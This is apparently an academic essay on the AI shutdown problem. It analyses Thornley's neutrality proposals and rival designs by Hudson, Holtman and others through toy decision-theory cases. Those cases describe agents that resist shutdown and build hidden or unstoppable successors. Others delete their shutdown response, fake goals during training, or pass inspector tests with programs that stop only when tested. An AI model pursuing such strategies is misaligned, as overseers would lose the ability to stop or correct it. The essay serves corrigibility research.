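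The coin toss illustrates the first part of this claim. Suppose the agent builds a device instead of a robot, and the device shuts the agent down early in four out of five cases after heads. The probability of heads with late shutdown falls from 50% to 10%, the same as for tails with late shutdown, so the average given late shutdown is $3.50. The agent still earns $2 given early shutdown. The device is therefore better than the robot at the same price. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would gain nothing from the device, because it would earn $2 after heads no matter when shutdown comes.

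The second part depends on how reliable the device is. If it fails after one heads in five, adding the robot raises the late average by 90 cents, from $3.50 to $4.40, which is slightly more than the robot brings in on its own. If the device fails only once in 500, the late average is already $4.97 and the robot adds about 2 cents. Thornley is right that almost any cost would then rule out the robot, but an agent with only a moderately reliable way of shutting itself down would still have good reason to build the robot.

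Thornley adds that even an agent that makes both commitments is only as likely to resist shutdown as to receive the best possible news. This is reassuring if the best news is a one-in-a-million discovery, but in the coin toss the probability of the best news is one half.

Calling this "harmless" also ignores the user, whose agent switches itself off whenever things go less than perfectly. And an agent that can't send itself the shutdown signal has to get someone else to send it, which may give it a reason to do the kind of deliberate damage that Soares and colleagues describe. People could avoid this by letting the agent request shutdown easily, but that would also make it easier for the agent to quit after bad news.

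### Changing its later self

An agent that can modify itself may not need a robot, because it can make its later self resist shutdown after good news. That later self is effectively a successor.

Thornley discusses this possibility in a footnote about Independence, a standard condition in decision theory. Independence requires that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a gamble between X and some third lottery Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X. Neutral agents violate it. Thornley's lotteries are:

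- **X:** $1 and early shutdown with probability 0.8, or $6 and late shutdown with probability 0.2.
- **Y:** $1 and early shutdown with probability 0.2, or $5 and late shutdown with probability 0.8.
- **Z:** $1 and late shutdown for certain.

A neutral agent prefers X to Y because X pays the same if shutdown is early and $1 more if it is late. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent Z on heads and either X or Y on tails. If shutdown is early, the agent earns $1 whichever option it gets. If shutdown is late, it earns an average of $1.83 if tails brings X and $2.78 if tails brings Y. The agent therefore wants tails to bring Y before the toss, but prefers X once the coin has landed tails.

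Someone could exploit this by charging the agent a few cents before the toss to replace X with Y, and a few more after tails to change back. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. An agent that foresaw this might modify itself so that it still preferred Y after tails. If X is what the agent gets by allowing shutdown and Y is what it gets by resisting, the modified agent will resist. Thornley accepts that this is a concern and gives the same reply as he does for the robot. He argues that self-modification is likely to be difficult and use a lot of resources, that the agent would likely use the fewest resources by modifying itself openly, and that the best modification would make it shut down after all but the best news.

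Another reply is that the agent has no general reason to turn its later self into an ordinary maximiser. In Allow and Resist, where there was no news to manage, a later self that stayed neutral would allow shutdown, while a maximiser would resist and make one fewer paperclip at both lengths of life. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to stay neutral. Harms's agent differed because it built a separate maximiser in Singapore, whose running time didn't count towards the length of the agent's own life. If the agent modifies itself, its later self's resistance only prolongs the agent's own life, and the agent gives no weight to that.

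### Would the agent fill in its missing preferences?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, give a more general reason to expect agents like this to change themselves. They argue that an agent with preferential gaps does better, by its own standards, if it commits itself to more complete preferences. Their example is two friends choosing a pizza, who swap one topping for another only if both prefer the new one. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom to anchovy, and David prefers anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose they start with mushroom and can get to pepperoni only by switching to anchovy first. John would veto the first swap and David the second, so they are stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

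They can fix this with a contract in which John agrees to allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David agrees to allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If one swap is likely to come up more often than the other, they can randomize whether each agreement takes effect, choosing probabilities that keep the chance of ending up with anchovy the same. The only overall effect is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. The pair now behave like one agent with complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell infer that a single agent with gaps in its preferences will tend to change itself in the same way, which would be a problem for any proposal that uses those gaps to keep an agent shutdownable.

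Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies that the friends get stuck because they look only one swap ahead and keep what they have by default. An agent that looks further ahead can accept anchovy because it foresees getting pepperoni next. Petersen proposes that the agent choose any plan that isn't worse than another available plan, and break later ties by avoiding anything worse than what it could have had earlier. He proves that an agent following this rule avoids such losses without completing its preferences. If unexpected options keep appearing, some gaps in its preferences may close in practice, but at least one option of each incomparable kind always remains open. An agent with ten possible lengths would therefore still choose arbitrarily among at least ten options.

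In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that this isn't enough for shutdown. He imagines one part of the agent that cares about outcomes where someone presses the button and another that cares about outcomes where nobody does. The two parts might agree to get the button pressed in some circumstances and to keep it from being pressed in others. Petersen answered that his rule alone was never meant to secure shutdownability and that Thornley's further conditions secure it, though he had not yet worked out formally how they combine with his rule.

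The coin-toss robot is very close to the bargain Wentworth describes. It improves the agent's prospects if shutdown comes late and doesn't worsen them if shutdown comes early, so both parts of the agent can accept it. Neutrality allows this bargain, and requires it if building the robot uses no resources.

But gaps in the agent's preferences don't seem to be the reason for it. Thornley points out that Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences between lotteries that allow all the same lengths, the only kind he expects it to face once it is at work. That leaves few gaps to fill. The agent may still want to change itself because it prefers Y before the toss and X afterwards. Petersen's results don't remove that conflict, because they describe agents whose later choices agree with their earlier plans.

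Thornley's answer to the money pumps for incomplete preferences is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. This fits badly with his treatment of the coin toss. An agent that sticks to its plans even when it would now prefer something else can plan to resist after tails and then do so, without a robot or self-modification. Suppose that resisting costs 50 cents, which the agent pays only after tails. The plan to resist then yields $1.50 given early shutdown and $3.11 given late shutdown. With equal weights, these total $4.61, compared with $4.50 for not interfering. Petersen's rule looks safer here because an agent following it uses past plans only to break ties and never has to act against its present preferences. Trainers who want to protect an agent's preference gaps should therefore probably teach it to remember what it has turned down, but not to stick to every plan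 it makes.

### Ignoring the signal

Self-modification raises another problem if shutdown just means the arrival of a signal. The agent could delete the part of its program that responds to the signal. When the signal arrived, it would still count as shut down, but it would carry on making paperclips as its own successor.

Soares and colleagues show that an agent built on utility indifference would make such a change for the slightest convenience, because it places no value on keeping its ability to shut down. A neutral agent's decision depends on whether it counts paperclips made after the shutdown signal arrives. Suppose it makes 3 paperclips per timestep, the wire runs out after three timesteps, and deleting its response to the signal takes the time needed to make one paperclip. If the agent leaves its program alone, it makes 3 paperclips if the signal arrives after timestep 1, 6 if it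 arrives after timestep 2 and 9 if it never arrives. If it deletes the response, it makes 8 in every case. An agent that counts all of these paperclips and gives the three cases equal weight will delete the response, since doing so raises the total across the cases from 18 to 24. An agent that stops counting when the signal arrives would count only 2, 5 and 8 after deleting the response, which is one fewer in each case, so Neutrality requires it to leave its program alone.

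## An agent whose goals end when it is shut down

The agent had reason to build the standby machine and the hardened factory only because it counted what they made after it was off. Trainers could try to remove that reason by giving the agent a goal that ends at shutdown. Suppose an agent earns money for a user and counts only money that arrives before the shutdown signal. It earns $10 a day and runs for one or two days. On the first day, it can spend $1 on a trading program that will bring in $15 after the agent is off.

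An agent that counted all the money would buy the program, because it raises the total from $10 to $24 at the shorter length and from $20 to $34 at the longer one. If the agent's goals end at shutdown, the program lowers the total it counts to $9 or $19, so Neutrality requires the agent not to buy it.

The limit also removes Clippy's reason to hide its successor. Clippy hid it in case people shut Clippy down and then fought the successor, which would cut the total from 99 paperclips to 40. An agent with the limit ignores that loss, since nearly all of those paperclips would be made after its own shutdown. If people who leave Clippy running would also leave its successor alone, as Thornley expects, building the successor openly yields one more paperclip than hiding it, whenever Clippy is shut down.

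### Why the limit needs POST

Without POST, the limit would make shutdown harder. Suppose two agents maximise expected money, and each can earn $10 a day for ten days. If people shut either one down after the first day, a program takes over and earns the same $10 a day. The agent that counts all the money expects $100 either way, so it has no reason to pay to stay on. The agent with the limit would count only the $10 it earned before the shutdown, so it would pay up to $90 to avoid being shut down early.

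The maximiser in Allow and Resist had the same incentive, though all the paperclips in that case were made before shutdown. POST removes that incentive, because paying $1 to delay shutdown leaves the agent a dollar worse off at each trajectory length.

### What the limit leaves in place

The combined effect of the limit and Neutrality+ is easiest to see as a kind of discounting. Suppose that the money arriving on a given day doesn't depend on how much longer the agent will run. The agent's score for an option is then

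W₁m₁ + W₂m₂ + W₃m₃ + …

where m₁ is the money that arrives on day 1, m₂ the money that arrives on day 2, and so on. W₁ is the combined weight of all lengths of at least one day, W₂ of all lengths of at least two days, and so on, always including "never shut down". A dollar that arrives on day 30 counts only at the lengths that reach day 30. If there are 100 possible lengths, from one day to 100, and they have equal weights that add up to 1, that dollar is worth 71 cents to the agent. A dollar on day 100 is worth one cent.

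A helper that starts earning money quickly can still be worth building. With these weights, a program that costs $1 on day 1 and earns 5 cents a day from day 2 is worth about $2.48, so the agent sets it up. If people then shut the agent down on day 3, the program keeps trading with the user's money. The agent has no reason to prevent this, and if adding an automatic expiry date cost 10 cents, Neutrality would require the agent to leave it out.

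But the agent also has no reason to pay for a helper to outlast it. Suppose that programs on the user's system stop by default when their maker receives the shutdown signal, and that removing this default costs 10 cents. An agent that counted income after its shutdown might well pay, but this agent wouldn't, because the program will run for as long as the agent does anyway. A default like this could therefore give people a good deal of protection, provided that the agent can't find a cheaper program without it.

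The default wouldn't help with copies that people launch separately. In the case of A and B, the limit makes A ignore what B makes after A has shut down. Jamming B's button then yields 7 paperclips instead of 8 if A stops after timestep 1, but still yields 19 instead of 12 if A stops after timestep 2. Neutrality+ with equal weights favours jamming it, by 26 to 20. The limit doesn't help with the coin-toss robot either, because all the money in that case arrives before shutdown.

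This limit is weakest when the agent might run for a very long time. If the agent never shuts down, everything happens before its shutdown, so the limit excludes nothing. Suppose the agent gives "never" a weight of one in a thousand and can spend $1 to build a program that would earn $1 a day for ten years. The 3,650 days of income are worth at least $3.65 to the agent, so it builds the program, even if it knows that people will almost certainly shut it down tonight. A very long life is another of the unlikely cases that, as Greenblatt warned, can decide what such agents do. Trainers can reduce the weight on "never", but a large enough payoff would still make the program worth building. A program that earned $1 a day forever would earn an infinite total, so trainers would also need to cap or discount distant income.

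A stricter limit would make the agent myopic, so that it cared only about the next timestep. It would then have no reason to build helpers whose benefits come later, but it would also give up large later gains for small immediate ones. In an example from Thornley's 2024 essay, an agent can receive either 1 unit of utility now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 10 units at every later timestep until shutdown. A myopic agent takes the first option, while an agent whose goal ends at shutdown can still choose the second.

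### Training an agent to stop counting

It may be hard to limit an agent's goals to the time before shutdown. In the training that Thornley proposed in 2024, each episode (one run of a task) ends with a notice that shutdown will occur at the next timestep. If no money arrives after that, an agent that wants money before shutdown and an agent that wants money whenever it arrives will make the same choices and get the same reward, so trainers can't tell which goal they have produced.

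*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, shows that whether an agent prefers to shut down can depend on rewards that its training left open. Their agent is in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it met in training. It can shut down, or it can go to a state it can keep revisiting. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 5, the other state has a reward of 2, and all future visits to that state are together worth one extra visit now. Shutdown is then better, by 5 to 4. But the agent's training is equally consistent with the two rewards being swapped, in which case carrying on is better, by 10 to 2.

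Krakovna and Kramar infer that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in such situations. Thorstad objects that this inference assumes an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. An AI that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one, because it has learned what theft is. This is a good objection, but it doesn't support the idea that an agent's goals would end at shutdown. If agents extend ordinary concepts to new cases, an agent trained to earn money for someone would probably count money that arrives after its shutdown, because the ordinary idea of earning money for someone includes money that arrives after the earner has stopped work.

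However, reward in training stops at shutdown, so an agent that came to care about whatever earned it reward might also learn goals that end there. Thornley quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on why this may fail for the agents people most want to build. People will try to train agents for long, ambitious tasks, which they may specify only roughly. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that a misaligned goal reaching beyond the training episode "might pop out of training naturally" and lead the agent to scheme, which means faking good behaviour in training to protect its goal.

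Trainers could add situations that separate the two goals, as Thornley suggests for gaps in neutrality training. For example, they could offer a choice between $5 before shutdown and a package of $3 before shutdown and $10 afterwards, and reward only the money that arrives before shutdown. An agent that counts only money received before shutdown takes the $5 and gets a reward of 5, while an agent that counts all money takes the package and gets a reward of 3.

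The agent has to believe that the $10 will arrive. If it has noticed that the simulated world always stops at shutdown, it will take the $5 whichever goal it has. Trainers would need to keep the world running after shutdown and give the agent evidence of this, such as bank records of payments made after other agents shut down. The agent's memories of its own earlier episodes couldn't serve as evidence, because training for POST depends on erasing them.

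Trainers would also need to vary the date of shutdown. An agent that always takes the $5 might have learned to ignore money that arrives after day 3. To rule this out, they could offer a payment on day 5 and reward the agent for counting it when shutdown comes on day 8 but not when shutdown comes on day 4.

All this assumes that the agent isn't already faking. Thornley argues that an agent trained to satisfy POST has no reason to fake Timestep Dominance, because it doesn't prefer longer lives and so doesn't want to preserve an ability to resist shutdown. That argument doesn't extend to the limit on the agent's goals. A neutral agent that counts all money has a reason to fake that limit, because later versions of it will leave less behind if training succeeds.

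Suppose the agent can keep its goal by taking the $5, and keeping it will bring the user another $30 once people deploy the trained version, which is in effect the agent's successor. Faking then yields $35, while taking the package yields $13. The difference is the same however long the episode lasts, so Neutrality requires the agent to fake. The best precaution is probably the one Thornley recommends for POST, which is to start at the very beginning of reinforcement learning, when the agent is unlikely to be capable of deception.

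### What the user loses

Trainers who reward the $5 teach the agent to turn down $13 of the user's money. How much this matters in practice depends on when results arrive. In Thornley's choice between exploiting for $1 and investing for $3, there is a 1% chance that the agent shuts down before the $3 arrives, so investing earns $2.97 on average. The limit does no harm here, because the agent has to be running to earn the $3. The next table also covers investments that pay out by themselves.

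| When the $3 arrives | Agent that counts all money | Agent that counts money before shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Timestep 2, if the agent is still running | Invests, 3 to 2 under Neutrality+ | Invests, 3 to 2 under Neutrality+ |
| Timestep 2, whether or not it is running | Must invest under Neutrality | Invests, 3 to 2 under Neutrality+ |
| After both possible shutdown times | Must invest under Neutrality | Must exploit under Neutrality |

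(The scores under Neutrality+ assume equal weights.) In the last row, the user loses $2 for certain.

Changing the weights can't help in that row, because exploiting is better at both lengths. It can help elsewhere, but the weights stay fixed when the user's plans change. If trainers give the later shutdown 99% of the weight, the agent will keep investing even when it knows that people are about to shut it down and the $3 will never arrive. Thornley criticises earlier proposals by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman partly because their agents would make long-term investments that they were extremely unlikely to complete, and a neutral agent with fixed weights can make the same mistake.

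In Thorstad's coin-collecting example, the agent loses performance for a different reason, which is that it often chooses the shorter run. Thorstad (2026) argues that some shutdown proposals have a high safety tax, but examines this only for POST training with the DReST reward. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their usefulness score leaves out this loss of performance, and that they consider the expected number of coins closer to what people normally mean by "useful".

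Thorstad's example doesn't transfer directly to deployed agents, which Thornley expects to choose between lotteries rather than pick at random how long to run. But a deployed agent still won't give anything up to run for longer, however much it could achieve in the extra time. The argument also doesn't cover agents whose goals end at shutdown, or all other approaches to the shutdown problem. Thorstad speaks well of an approach in which the AI is uncertain what people want and treats a shutdown request as evidence of their wishes.

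Limiting an agent's goals to the time before its shutdown can add to the loss Thorstad describes. Suppose the short run offers one coin and the long run offers 100. A DReST agent then leaves 49.5 coins behind on average. If its goals also end at shutdown, it has no reason to build a successor to collect them.

The limit can also lead an agent to harm its user. With the 100 equal weights from earlier, $100 borrowed on day 1 is worth $100 to the agent, while a repayment of $110 on day 30 counts as a loss of only about $78. The agent takes the loan, and the user pays $10 in interest for nothing. The agent might also cancel the user's home insurance for a refund.

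For many tasks, trainers could avoid such problems by rewarding the quality of what the agent delivers. A legal summary is accurate or inaccurate when the agent hands it over, so the agent can have good reason to write it well without caring whether the user wins the case next year. The limit suits short jobs like this, but it suits managing someone's savings much less well, because nobody can fully judge that work on the day the agent stops.

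Trainers could instead have the agent count the value, at shutdown, of what it leaves behind. A signed invoice for $100 might count as $95, and the unpaid loan as a debt of nearly $110. The agent would then no longer borrow needlessly. But the trading program that will earn $15 after shutdown would also have a value at shutdown, perhaps $14, so the agent would again have reason to buy it for $1. To prevent this, trainers would need a rule that excludes successors from the valuation but keeps invoices in it.

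## An agent trained to build only successors that can be shut down

Trainers could instead let the agent care about the future but teach it to build only successors that people can shut down. In the 2024 essay, Thornley expects that an agent would have to want to do this for its own sake, and would likewise have to want to repair a broken shutdown button for its own sake. Training such goals raises the problems that led Thornley to look for a simpler condition. Trainers may reward the wrong behaviour, the agent may learn a goal that only resembles the intended one, or it may fake the intended goal to protect goals it already has. Thornley argues that neutrality makes the last two problems less serious.

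### Nine wires out of ten

Thornley starts with the shutdown button and compares a neutral agent with one that maximises expected money. Repairing the button uses resources, so both agents have some reason not to acquire the goal of repairing it. The maximiser has a further reason, because a working button makes early shutdown more likely and early shutdown means less money. The neutral agent lacks this further reason because it doesn't care how likely early shutdown is.

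Suppose training gives both agents an urge to repair the button, but connecting nine wires satisfies the urge and the button needs ten to work. The maximiser then has a strong reason to stop at nine, because the button still won't work. Thornley says the neutral agent has no reason to prefer stopping at nine if connecting all ten uses the same resources, and concludes that the urge is likely to generalise better in the neutral agent.

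Connecting ten wires takes longer than connecting nine, though, so the condition about resources fails in the example itself. If each wire takes a cent's worth of time, stopping at nine leaves the neutral agent a cent better off at every length, and Neutrality requires it to stop there. But the maximiser gains far more by stopping at nine. Suppose it earns another $100 if it avoids early shutdown, and a working button raises the chance of early shutdown from 10% to 60%. Connecting the tenth wire then costs it $50.01 on average, so to get a real repair, trainers would have to make it care about that wire about five thousand times as much as the neutral agent must. Thornley's conclusion therefore still holds without the condition, as long as trainers can make the neutral agent care about the tenth wire at all.

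The argument about faking is similar. An agent that would lose very little by acquiring a goal has little reason to deceive its trainers about whether it has that goal. Thornley suggests that trainers could give it a stronger reason to be honest by using tests that reward honesty. For example, they could offer the agent some computing power to spend on anything it wants, and watch what it does.

### From the button to successors

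To extend the argument to successors, Thornley also has to assume that trainers have found a way to stop the agent caring about what happens after its own shutdown. A successor that accepts shutdown and one that refuses it behave much alike until people want the agent and its successors to stop. A neutral agent knows that it won't resist, so it expects to shut down soon after people want it to. If it doesn't care what happens after that, it doesn't care about the only period in which the two kinds of successor behave differently. It therefore has little reason to avoid acquiring the goal of building only successors that accept shutdown, or to fake having that goal. Thornley lists this among the issues still to address and is uncertain about much of it.

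The extra assumption makes a large difference. For example, suppose an agent earns $10 a day for a user and runs for one or two days. On the first day it sets up a program that earns $4 on each day the agent is running, and another $20 after the agent shuts down if the program is still running. People will shut down the program along with the agent if they can. Building the program so that it can be shut down costs $1.

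| What the agent counts | Stoppable program (one day, two days) | Unstoppable program (one day, two days) |
|---|---|---|
| Money that arrives before its shutdown | $13, $27 | $14, $28 |
| All money | $13, $27 | $34, $48 |

If the agent's goals end at shutdown, the stoppable program is worse by $1 at each length, which is what the off switch costs. A fairly weak trained preference for stoppable programs could outweigh that. If the agent counts all money, the stoppable program is worse by $21 at each length, and neutrality doesn't reduce the difference. An agent that maximised expected money would also lose $21, however likely each length was. Neutrality helped with the button because a working button affects how long the agent itself runs, whereas an off switch on a successor affects how long something else runs.

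A case like that of the wires arises here too. Suppose the agent is trained to prefer programs that stop when inspectors test them, and a fake that stops only during tests costs the same to write as a program that always stops. An agent whose goals end at shutdown has no reason to choose the fake. For an agent that counts all money, the fake is worth $20 more at each length, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose it. Such an agent also has $21 at stake in whether training gives it the goal, so it has much more reason to deceive its trainers than Thornley's argument allows.

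Neutrality still helps Thornley's argument if the agent's goals end at its own shutdown. A maximiser whose goals ended there too would resist being shut down. It would therefore expect to be running when people came to stop its successor, and would want a successor that could resist them. The argument depends on the agent and its successor being shut down at about the same time, and a neutral agent doesn't try to separate the two shutdowns.

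People may still stop or correct a successor while its maker keeps running. Corrigibility covers correction as well as shutdown, and people often correct software without shutting down whatever wrote it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will find the trading program too aggressive after the first day and retrain it, so that it earns $1 a day instead of $4. An unstoppable program would refuse the retraining. The stoppable one then loses another $1.50 on average if its maker runs for two days, and $148.50 if its maker runs for 100, and all of that money would have arrived before the maker's shutdown. The stoppable program also earns less before the maker's shutdown if people want everything off but the maker's own button fails for a while. Such failures may be rare, but a neutral agent with fixed weights doesn't give a possible length of time before its shutdown less weight for being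 unlikely.

### Training for corrigibility as a whole

Harms accepted that an agent of Thornley's kind, told to build only corrigible successors, would lack the usual reason to resist. But Harms asked how trainers could teach that rule without running into the problems of reward and generalisation that Thornley's proposal is meant to avoid. Harms thought it easier to train an AI to be corrigible in general, since such an AI would build corrigible successors without needing a separate rule.

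A rule about successors has to define "successor," and an agent may be able to get around the definition. A generally corrigible agent would care whether people could still correct what it had set in motion, whether or not it counted as a successor. But general corrigibility requires more of an agent, and training that narrowly misses it may produce an agent that resists retraining. If trainers get the successor rule wrong in a neutral agent, they can at least shut that agent down.

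Thornley conceded the advantage but still preferred to train for neutrality first and leave true corrigibility or full alignment to a second stage. That stage could shape the agent's preferences between trajectories of the same length. POST doesn't restrict those preferences, so an agent can satisfy it and also prefer, among trajectories of any given length, those in which people can stop whatever it has built. Thornley pointed out that this would give people two lines of defence.

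In the 2025 paper, Thornley argues that when the work is done in this order, only POST has to succeed the first time, and people then get as many tries as they like at making the agent useful. Thornley is responding to the common worry that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try", because a misaligned agent won't allow another.

Those later attempts are risky because the agent could build successors during them. Between the two stages, the agent accepts its own shutdown but has no rule about what it builds. If each attempt at the second stage carries a 5% chance that the agent will set up a successor that can't be shut down before anyone intervenes, ten attempts carry a 40% chance. Trainers should therefore keep the agent away from the means of building successors until the second stage is finished, and teach it about successors in simulation. However, the agent may then learn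 to behave as intended only in simulations.

### Leaving successors to the rest of the goal

Harms wants a broad definition of corrigibility, but *Simplifying Corrigibility* (Hudson 2024) favors the narrowest one possible, under which an agent is corrigible if it doesn't resist shutdown or changes to its goals. Hudson thinks this is the only part of the problem that is "anti-natural", meaning that a ranking of ways the world might end up can't straightforwardly express it. On this view, everything else can go into the agent's ordinary goal.

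On this view, an agent that builds an unstoppable AI makes the same kind of mistake as one that steers an asteroid into the Earth or removes the oxygen from the atmosphere. These are all failures of safe exploration, and an agent that preferred low-impact, reversible outcomes would avoid them without a special rule about successors. Hudson named Thornley's proposal as one that becomes more promising if someone can solve safe exploration separately, but knew of almost nobody working on that problem.

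In the discussion, Harms asked why it matters whether a ranking of end states can express a goal, since trainers can teach a robot to do backflips even though a backflip leaves no mark on the end state. Hudson replied that the robot learns only some kinds of backflip, while an agent that avoids manipulating people has to avoid every kind of manipulation. A ban on unstoppable successors must be just as complete, but it seems easier to express as a ranking of outcomes. Another question in the discussion was how anyone could tell, from the state of the universe in 100 years, whether an AI had manipulated them in 2032. An unstoppable machine would be part of that state if it were still running.

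A preference for reversible outcomes is compatible with POST, because it can hold between trajectories of the same length. It fits less well with goals that end at shutdown. An agent with such goals ignores later profits, as Thornley wants, but it also ignores any irreversible damage its successor does later. Trainers could address this by penalising the agent when it sets up something that people can't undo. In the trading program example, a penalty equivalent to $2 would be enough to deter an agent that counts only money made before its shutdown, while an agent that counts all money would need a penalty of more than $21.

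*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) addresses successors directly, because a corrigible agent is of little value if it soon replaces itself with a more capable agent that isn't corrigible. The agent might do this because corrigible successors take more resources to create, or because they achieve less once people start changing the successors' goals. A large enough penalty would deter it, but Hudson notes that an agent with a lot to gain will also put a lot of resources into escaping the penalty on a technicality. Suppose a contractor will write the unstoppable trading program for $5, and the penalty covers only programs that the agent writes itself. An agent that counts all money then gets $29 or $43 by hiring the contractor, but only $13 or $27 from the stoppable program. An agent whose goals end at shutdown gets only $9 or $23 from the contractor's program, so it builds the stoppable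 one.

Hudson's main proposal changes how the agent values successors that people can correct. Each agent can freely refuse any update to itself or its descendants. Before acting, it predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused all updates. Its reward is that prediction plus a small bonus for accepting updates. The agent therefore accepts them, but it chooses what to build as though they would never happen. It now treats both trading programs as certain to earn the $20 after shutdown. The stoppable one is then worse by only $1, so a modest penalty on the other is enough to make the agent build it stoppable.

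This scheme doesn't depend on POST, and Hudson criticises Thornley's proposal for letting very unlikely events drive an agent's choices. But Hudson's treatment of successors assumes that trainers know exactly which actions create the wrong kind of successor, and Hudson expects the mechanism for refusing updates on behalf of every descendant to be hard to set up. The experiments tested whether agents in small grids would accept shutdown on the way to a goal, or a change of goal while picking fruit, but none involved building a successor.

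*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) proposes an agent with five separate goals, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The task reward has an upper limit, and the safety goals have enough weight that no amount of task reward can outweigh them. The paper explicitly requires "corrigible progeny" and proves a bound on the probability of safety violations that covers agents which create further agents, even if training gets the goals slightly wrong. No successor could then bring the agent enough task reward to override this requirement, but the agent would still have to recognise that the requirement applies to the contractor's program.

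### The engine factory

Trainers may not need to teach the rule if agents already have an incentive to control what they build. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) expects most advanced agents to have this incentive. An agent in an unpredictable world can't be sure which subtasks it will need later, so a subagent it can stop and redirect is more valuable, even if the controls use extra resources. Holtman relies on this expectation to meet his design's requirement that subagents obey shutdown commands.

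Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory. The agent gains 2 points for each petrol car it makes until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points for each one after that. It can build a second assembly line run by a subagent, and a line that obeys a stop signal costs the same as one that doesn't. A basic version of Holtman's corrigible agent is indifferent between the two lines because it plans roughly as though nobody will ever press the button. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation in which the agent could no longer reach a minimum score after a press. After a press, an unstoppable line making ten petrol cars per timestep would lose 20 points per timestep, so the improved agent avoids the penalty by building the stoppable line.

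The penalty has no effect on a line that makes only petrol engines. The score counts finished cars, so engines can pile up forever without lowering the score, and the agent has no reason to make the engine line stoppable. Trainers could count engines as well, but a line that made only pistons would still go unpenalized. For cases like these, Holtman relies instead on the general incentive to keep control.

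Holtman also suggests making stoppable components the cheapest ones on the open market. This would work for an agent like Harms's, which built an ordinary maximiser to save keystrokes. In the trading example, it would remove the $1 cost of an off switch, but not the $20 that the program loses when people use the switch.

Holtman also suggests penalising the agent for leaving any unstoppable subagent in the world, which requires definitions of "subagent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. To show why this is difficult, Holtman describes a hobby club that the agent starts and subsidises, where people enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. The agent can stop paying when people press the button, but it isn't clear whether it may disband the club or must stop the members from continuing with their own money. Holtman thinks property rights might be a good starting point for deciding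 what the agent must stop. But if the agent only has to stop what it owns, an agent that wants more engines has a reason to give its factories away.

### Who can stop the successor once its maker is off

Holtman describes an incentive for the maker to keep control, but that doesn't mean people will have control too. Suppose again that an off switch costs $1, but also lets the maker redirect the trading program on the first day and earn an extra $3. The maker can share the switch with people for free. If it does, they will stop the program when they shut down the maker.

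| Who can stop the program | Agent that counts all money (one day, two days) | Agent that counts money before its shutdown (one day, two days) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $34, $48 | $14, $28 |
| Only the maker | $36, $50 | $16, $30 |
| The maker and people | $16, $30 | $16, $30 |

Both agents prefer to have a switch, as Holtman predicts. The agent that counts all money keeps the switch to itself, because sharing it would lose $20 at each length, and once that agent is off, nobody can stop the program. Such an agent wouldn't count as shut down under Carey and Everitt's definition, which includes subagents. The agent whose goals end at shutdown is indifferent about sharing, so even a very weak trained preference for sharing would be enough to make it share, as long as people don't use the switch while that agent is still running.

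People can ask the maker to stop its successors until they shut the maker down. Holtman's simulated agent stops the second line without a separate request. It signals the line after the button press, and the line stops one timestep later. But that agent stays on after the press to make electric cars. An agent that shuts down as soon as it receives the shutdown signal may be off before it has stopped anything. People would do better to have the successors stopped before they shut down the maker, or to make sure that the successors stop on their own.

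One of Holtman's designs for the agent's own button shows how that might work. An operations centre regularly sends the agent a signed message permitting it to continue, and the agent treats silence as a press of the button. A successor could need similar messages to keep running. If its maker sent them, the successor would stop whenever the maker did, even if a car had destroyed the maker. If people sent the messages, they could stop a trading program and leave a hospital's heating controller running. Either arrangement would lose money for an agent that counts income after its shutdown, so that agent would have a $20 incentive to leave out the check for messages.

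Hudson's scheme needs a similar decision about whether silence counts as approval. Updating a successor requires the approval of the successor and every agent before it in the line, but a maker that is off can't approve anything. Counting silence as approval seems much safer, because if it counted as refusal, shutting down the maker would make its descendants permanently impossible to correct.

A successor may also build successors of its own. If the agent copies itself, the copy inherits whatever preference for shared switches training has produced. A simple trading program has no such preference, but it probably won't build anything. The difficult case is a capable model that the agent downloads and sets to work. People may be able to switch that model off, but then find that it has left something running that they have no switch for.
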